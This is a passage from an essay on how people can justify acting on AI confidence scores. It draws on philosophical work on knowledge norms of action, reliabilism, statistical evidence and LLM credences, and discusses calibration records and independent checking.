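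The developers also knew what kind of cases each system would handle. KnowNo's cut-off was set using scenarios like those in its tests, and MASAI's software read only mammograms. A chatbot gets questions of every kind, so its scores are harder to interpret.

No study varied these features one at a time, so this explanation is an inference from quite different experiments. It still suggests that a chatbot's developer could do more with a confidence score than display it. For example, the system could look up any answer with a low score and show the relevant passage from the source. The survey respondents preferred sources to confidence ratings, and some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they didn't always have time to open a link.

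## Whether acting on a signal requires knowledge

A rule that accepts every answer with more than a 90% chance of being right assumes that people may act on a probability. Standard decision theory supports this assumption. Under that theory, a rational person takes the action with the highest expected utility, which depends only on their credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities) and utilities (measures of how good or bad each outcome would be). Whether they know anything about the matter affects the choice only through their credences.

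Hawthorne and Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* (2008) that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. Philosophers call this the knowledge norm of action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, philosophers have proposed similar norms for asserting and believing.

Hawthorne and Stanley's main evidence is the way people criticise each other. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent, even if the doctor was very confident and the needle turns out to be safe. They also describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for the ticket, and the holder reasons, "I will lose, so the ticket will bring me nothing, so I should take the cent." The first step is 99.99% likely to be true, but the reasoning is absurd. They think it is absurd because the holder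 doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

A decision theorist can say that the ticket is worth 50 cents on average, so one cent is a bad price. But suppose the offer is $5 for a ticket worth $2 on average. Selling is now right, yet "I will lose" still seems a bad reason to sell. The decision theorist can reply that the mistake is rounding 99.99% up to 100%, which would lead to bad choices at other prices. Whichever explanation is correct, someone makes the same mistake if they see a 95% confidence score and plan as if the answer were certain to be right.

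### Acting on a known chance

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected to the knowledge norm with an everyday case. Jane thinks there is a 40% chance of rain and takes an umbrella. This is sensible, even though she doesn't know it will rain and it probably won't.

Hawthorne and Stanley answer that Jane takes the umbrella because the chance of rain is high enough to make an umbrella worth carrying, and she can know that. Her reason isn't that it will rain. If she had believed that, she might have cancelled her walk. By "chance", they mean how probable something is given everything the person knows. If three out of five people tell a driver that a restaurant is to the left, the driver may know that it is more likely to be on the left. The driver can also act on the known fact that three out of five people said so, without considering probability. Hawthorne and Stanley use this second option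 to explain how children and animals may act sensibly under uncertainty without a concept of probability.

The same reply applies to confidence signals. System B was right on 475 of 500 checked answers that it marked 95%. A user doesn't know that the next such answer is right, but can know this record and treat it as a reason to accept the answer while allowing for error. The user should also mention the chance of error when passing the answer on. Hawthorne and Stanley compare acting without knowledge to the fault of a junior cook who says a cake is done without knowing whether it is. A user who tells a colleague the answer as a fact, without the 95%, makes a similar mistake.

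They make a related point about conditional orders. If the head chef says to take the cake out when it is done, the cook shouldn't act on a guess, even a correct one. An order to an AI agent to delete any file that nobody needs is of this kind, and the agent may have no way to find out whether anybody needs a file. If a company instead tells the agent to archive any file with a score above 95%, the agent can check the score, but the company then has to justify the rule from the record.

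This reply has a weakness, because a record of past answers is not the same as the chance that a new one is right. B's developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was at most 6.9%. But if a 99.99% probability isn't enough to know that a ticket will lose, 95% confidence hardly seems enough to know that this limit holds. Hawthorne and Stanley can say that the developer's reason is the known count of 25 errors in 500. However, that count supports accepting the next answer only if the next question is similar to the earlier ones, and people often have to judge that it is similar without knowing it. Decision theory handles this more easily, since it lets a person spread their credence over several possible error rates.

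### Credences too fragile to count as knowledge

Mueller and Ross (2017), in *Knowledge Dethroned*, argue that acting properly doesn't require knowledge even of chances. In their example, Elvis wants to protect his blue suede shoes, and buying an umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 39.992%. His credence is 40%, which matches his evidence, so he should buy it. But nobody can judge evidence that finely. If the evidence had supported only 39%, Elvis could easily have believed 40% anyway. His belief that the chance is above the break-even point could therefore easily have been false, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge. If he is still right to buy the umbrella, acting properly doesn't require such knowledge.

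*Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* (Pavese 2020) explains the philosopher Sarah Moss's different account of how knowledge and uncertainty fit together, on which credences can themselves be knowledge. A high credence in rain is true if rain is likely, and safe if the person could not easily have had it when rain was unlikely. Someone's 95% confidence in B's answer to a general question might therefore be knowledge, but the same confidence in its answer about tax law would not be, because only 80% of such answers are right. This account doesn't help Elvis, because his credence isn't safe.

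Rich (2021), in *The key to the knowledge norm of action is ambiguity*, accepts that Elvis may not know the chance of rain precisely but denies that he should calculate as if it were exactly 40%. Perhaps he knows only that it lies between 35% and 45%. In Rich's version of the example, buying the umbrella is worth about 30 units whatever the weather. Not buying it is worth about 32.5 on average if the chance of rain is 35%, and about 27.5 if it is 45%. If Elvis is cautious and compares the worst cases, he buys. If he gives the best and worst cases equal weight, the two options tie. Rich treats the difference between these attitudes as a matter of taste, so either can be rational.

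One could object that the ends of the range are as fragile as the original 40%, since it's unclear why one end should be 45% and not 44.9%. Rich can answer that Elvis only has to act on what he knows and doesn't have to know exactly where his knowledge stops. That seems fair, but it means Elvis can't always tell whether he is following the norm.

Mueller and Ross's objection is a serious challenge to a universal norm, but it matters less to someone setting a threshold. When a credence is so close to the break-even point that a tiny error would change the decision, the two options are worth almost the same, so the user loses little by choosing either one. In Rich's version, Elvis loses at most about half a unit if he misjudges the chance of rain by one percentage point.

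*Knowledge in Action* argues that the two pictures conflict less than Bayesian critics suppose. One way to combine them is to say that Jane knows it may rain, and her credence determines how much weight to give this reason. Other philosophers apply the knowledge norm only to full reliance, which means deciding as if error were impossible. A nurse who gives a chatbot's recommended dose without further checks relies fully on the answer. A nurse who uses the answer to decide which page of the prescribing guide to open relies on it only in part, and needs only a reasonable credence. This narrower norm is easier to defend and still rules out many careless uses of a confidence score.

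### When knowing is not enough

The opposite problem arises when someone knows the answer but a mistake would be terrible. *How to act on what you know* (Heil, 2024) discusses a quiz in which a right answer wins a jelly bean and a wrong one brings an extremely painful electric shock. A contestant knows, but isn't absolutely certain, that Julius Caesar was born in 100 BC. If knowledge counts as a probability of 1, as Hawthorne and Stanley suggest, the contestant should answer, but most people would stay silent. If the jelly bean is worth 1 and the shock −1,000, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 99.9%.

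Hawthorne and Stanley offer two replies. The contestant may no longer know the date once so much depends on it. Or answering may be correct but show a habit that would cause disaster in similar cases where the person only seems to know. Heil prefers to say that higher stakes change how we should rely on what we know, so that we again allow for the possibility of being wrong.

Hospitals have staff confirm a patient's name before an operation even when everyone in the room knows who the patient is. Similarly, another check can be worthwhile before an AI agent does something irreversible, even when the action is known to be safe.

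### Bets and verdicts

Suppose 99 of the 100 students on a course cheated by having a chatbot write their essays, and nobody knows who the honest student is. Betting at even odds that Maria, one of the students, cheated would be very sensible, but punishing her on this evidence alone seems wrong. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a well-known legal version in which the Blue Bus company runs 80% of a city's buses and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The company's share of the buses doesn't seem enough to hold it liable.

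Part of the explanation may be that punishing an innocent person does more harm than losing a bet, so a verdict needs a higher probability. But the required probability can't be the only difference. Suppose that half the students on another course cheated, and a teaching assistant reports seeing Tom paste in a chatbot's essay. Such reports are right 95% of the time. Many people would find this report a better basis for punishment than the statistic about Maria, although the probability of guilt is lower.

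Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of evidence differ. Written in odds, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid E)}{P(\text{false}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{true})}{P(E\mid\text{false})}$$

where *E* is the evidence about the particular case. The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, says how much more often such evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

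| Case | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, from the class statistic | 99 to 1 | 1 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| Tom, from the assistant's report | 1 to 1 | 19 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| An answer that system A marks 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| An answer that system B marks 95% | 4 to 1 | 4.75 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

The whole case against Maria existed before anyone looked at what she did, and it would be the same if she were the honest student. If Tom had been honest, the assistant would probably have had nothing to report.

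Decision theorists can explain the difference by appealing to consequences. If teachers punished everyone on a course whenever cheating was common enough, students would gain nothing by being honest. Avoiding that outcome has a utility like any other, so we don't need a separate norm about knowledge. Defenders of the knowledge norm can answer that punishing Maria would seem just as wrong if it happened only once and nobody found out. The teacher would still be declaring that she cheated, and punishing her for it, without knowing that she did. Hawthorne and Stanley make a similar point with a woman whose husband goes missing in a war and who, after five years, reasonably assumes that he is dead and remarries. When he comes home, he can still complain that she didn't know he was dead.

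System A's constant score is like the class statistic, because it provides no information about the particular answer. B's score is closer to the assistant's report, since 59% of B's right answers get a score of 95%, but only 12.5% of its wrong ones do. But a likelihood ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee that the score depends on evidence about the particular answer. If students from one school cheated more often, software that accused students because of their school could also have a ratio above 1, without any evidence about what a particular student did.

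Many safety decisions resemble the bet, such as choosing which answers to check, deciding how many radiologists should read a scan, and pausing an AI agent whose last action looked suspicious. A wrong decision to check or pause mainly wastes time, and nobody has to be accused of wrongdoing. Accusing a student, closing a customer's account for fraud or reporting a chatbot user to the police is more like a verdict. A bank could reasonably use a 99% fraud score to delay a payment while someone calls the customer, but it should have evidence about what the customer did before it closes the account.

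Releasing a powerful AI system has features of both. The developer isn't accusing anyone, but it is taking a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and it may not get to repeat the decision often enough for the losses and gains to average out.

### Reliable on average and reliable nearby

Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, says that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Vandenburgh notes that this suits machine learning, because a model's accuracy in use is also the chance that someone who believes its output will be right. If B is right on 95% of the answers to which it gives 95% confidence, a user can be justified in believing them without understanding how B works. This is probably the best philosophical argument for relying on an opaque system with a good record. Supporters of this argument look for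 more than good test scores, including a history of successful use, evidence that the system copes with new conditions, and support from experts in the field.

Vandenburgh objects that a reliable process can still be right by luck. The standard example of such luck is a clock stopped at 8:14. Someone who happens to look at it at 8:14 has a true belief about the time, but would have been wrong a minute later. Many philosophers think knowledge has to be safe, meaning the belief could not easily have been false.

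Medical software can fail this test. Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector that learned from X-rays of infected patients in one collection and uninfected patients in another. The collections differed in other ways, such as how much space the images showed above the patient's shoulders, and the detector learned to use these differences. It did worse on images in which researchers had combined healthy lungs with the background of Covid patients' X-rays, so a correct diagnosis from such a detector may depend partly on where the patient stood.

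A detector can also become unsafe because of the mix of patients it is used on. Suppose it responds to signs in the lungs but can't distinguish Covid from SARS. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, 99% of its Covid diagnoses are right. With 50 SARS patients, the share falls to 67%, and even the correct diagnoses could easily have been wrong. Vandenburgh compares this to another of Goldman's examples, in which a driver happens to look at a real barn in an area full of painted barn fronts.

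A system can be safe even if irrelevant information affects its calculations. For example, Vandenburgh describes a model that decides whether *x* is 0 or 1 by calculating *x* + 0.3*xy* and checking whether the result is above 0.5. The irrelevant value *y*, also 0 or 1, can change the result, but the model's answer is always right. To be safe, a system has to resist only the attacks that are likely where people use it.

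A reliabilist can accept much of this. The detector is only 67% reliable in the hospital with 50 SARS patients, so a reliabilist also has a reason not to trust it there. Reliabilists and Vandenburgh disagree about shortcuts that work in practice, such as identifying gulls by the water behind them. A reliabilist would count the system's answers as knowledge if it has a good record with gulls, but Vandenburgh would not, because the system would call a different bird a gull if it were on the same water.

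The main reason for a user to test nearby cases is that a model whose accuracy depends on a shortcut can start failing without warning when its surroundings change. Deciding which cases count as near takes judgment and raises much the same problem as choosing a reference class. Moving a patient a few centimetres is a small change in the world but changes much of the X-ray image. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's image with a Covid patient's, the two files would be identical even though the patients' conditions were very different.

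### Belief, testimony or instrument

Researchers often write as if a model's confidence score showed how strongly the model believes something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether it does, and defend three claims:

- **What researchers mean.** They generally mean such statements literally. Many say that they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they distinguish this from merely imitating a well-calibrated person.
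- **Whether models have credences.** This is plausible, but the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can use a model's activations to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. But this would also be possible if the model had desires about the statement that happened to correlate with its truth.
- **Whether current methods measure them.** Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not reveal them.

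Agreement among a model's samples depends on the temperature and other settings that a user can change, but changing them presumably doesn't alter what the model believes. Keeling and Street think suitable settings could avoid this distortion. Even then, we would need a reason to think that the share of matching answers equals a credence.

Self-check scores usually compare only the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Adding synonyms such as "absolutely" still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which are also reasonable answers. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability for "yes" and a 12% probability for "probably" into one credence. Asking the same question in different words can also change the probabilities.

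The steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is some evidence that models have credences, because credences are usually thought to help cause behaviour. In Kumaran's follow-up, verbal confidence tracked commitment more closely than correctness, which supports the doubts about measurement.

Defenders of a contrary view argue that chatbots are indifferent to truth. They call chatbot output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In their view, it is misleading to say that a model lies or hallucinates when it gets something wrong, because developers designed it to produce convincing text and not to represent the world. The modest form of the argument doesn't assume that the model intends anything, since a model without attitudes can't care about truth.

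This is a good reason not to take "I am 95% sure" as a sincere report. It is less convincing as a description of how developers build models, now that some developers reward models for correct answers and accurate confidence. In any case, a signal can be useful without any concern for truth behind it, as a thermometer reading is.

The score may be more like testimony. Vandenburgh points out that a model's output, like a person's statement, conveys information through reasoning that others can't see. But a person who says "I'm 95% sure" takes some responsibility for it, and we can ask for reasons or blame them if they were careless. A model may produce reasons on request, but it can't be held responsible for them in the same way. The company that publishes the score can be held responsible, for instance if it promises a maximum error rate and pays customers when the rate is higher.

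The comparison with an instrument fits better, though Vandenburgh notes that we usually understand how instruments work much better than how models do. Keeling and Street grant that if people only want calibrated probabilities, an observable signal that provides them is enough, whether or not it reflects credences. Users therefore don't need to settle whether machines have beliefs, provided they have a record of how the signal performs.

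### Correct answers have to come from somewhere else

Nobody can build that record from the signal alone. Suppose B assigns 95% confidence to each of 500 answers. The answers and scores could be the same whether 475 of the answers were right or only 50, so no calculation that uses only this information can show how many are right. Someone has to check some of the answers against evidence about their subject.

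A thermometer maker checks a thermometer against melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures are known from other evidence. Comparing two thermometers from the same faulty batch would show only that they agree. Likewise, using a copy of a model to mark the model's answers would show only that the two agree.

The independent evidence can be a person's judgment, a computer's step-by-step check of a mathematical proof, or a comparison of a forecaster's predictions with the weather that followed. Contradictions between a model's answers can expose some errors without such evidence, but they can't show that the remaining answers are right.

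A user can act on a signal without knowing whether a particular answer is true, but only because someone has checked other answers. Relying on the signal is therefore hardest to justify when answers can't be checked for a long time, or at all. Suppose a company asks a model how likely a new drug is to cause harm after thirty years. The company can test the model on older drugs whose long-term effects are already known, as long as the model didn't learn those results in training. It then has to assume that the signal works equally well for the new drug.

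A decision theorist would assign a credence to that assumption and weigh the possible harm against what might be lost by waiting. Hawthorne and Stanley would let the company treat the results for older drugs as a reason for its decision, but would not let it treat the claim that the new drug is safe as one. Either way, the company should keep monitoring patients after the drug goes on sale.
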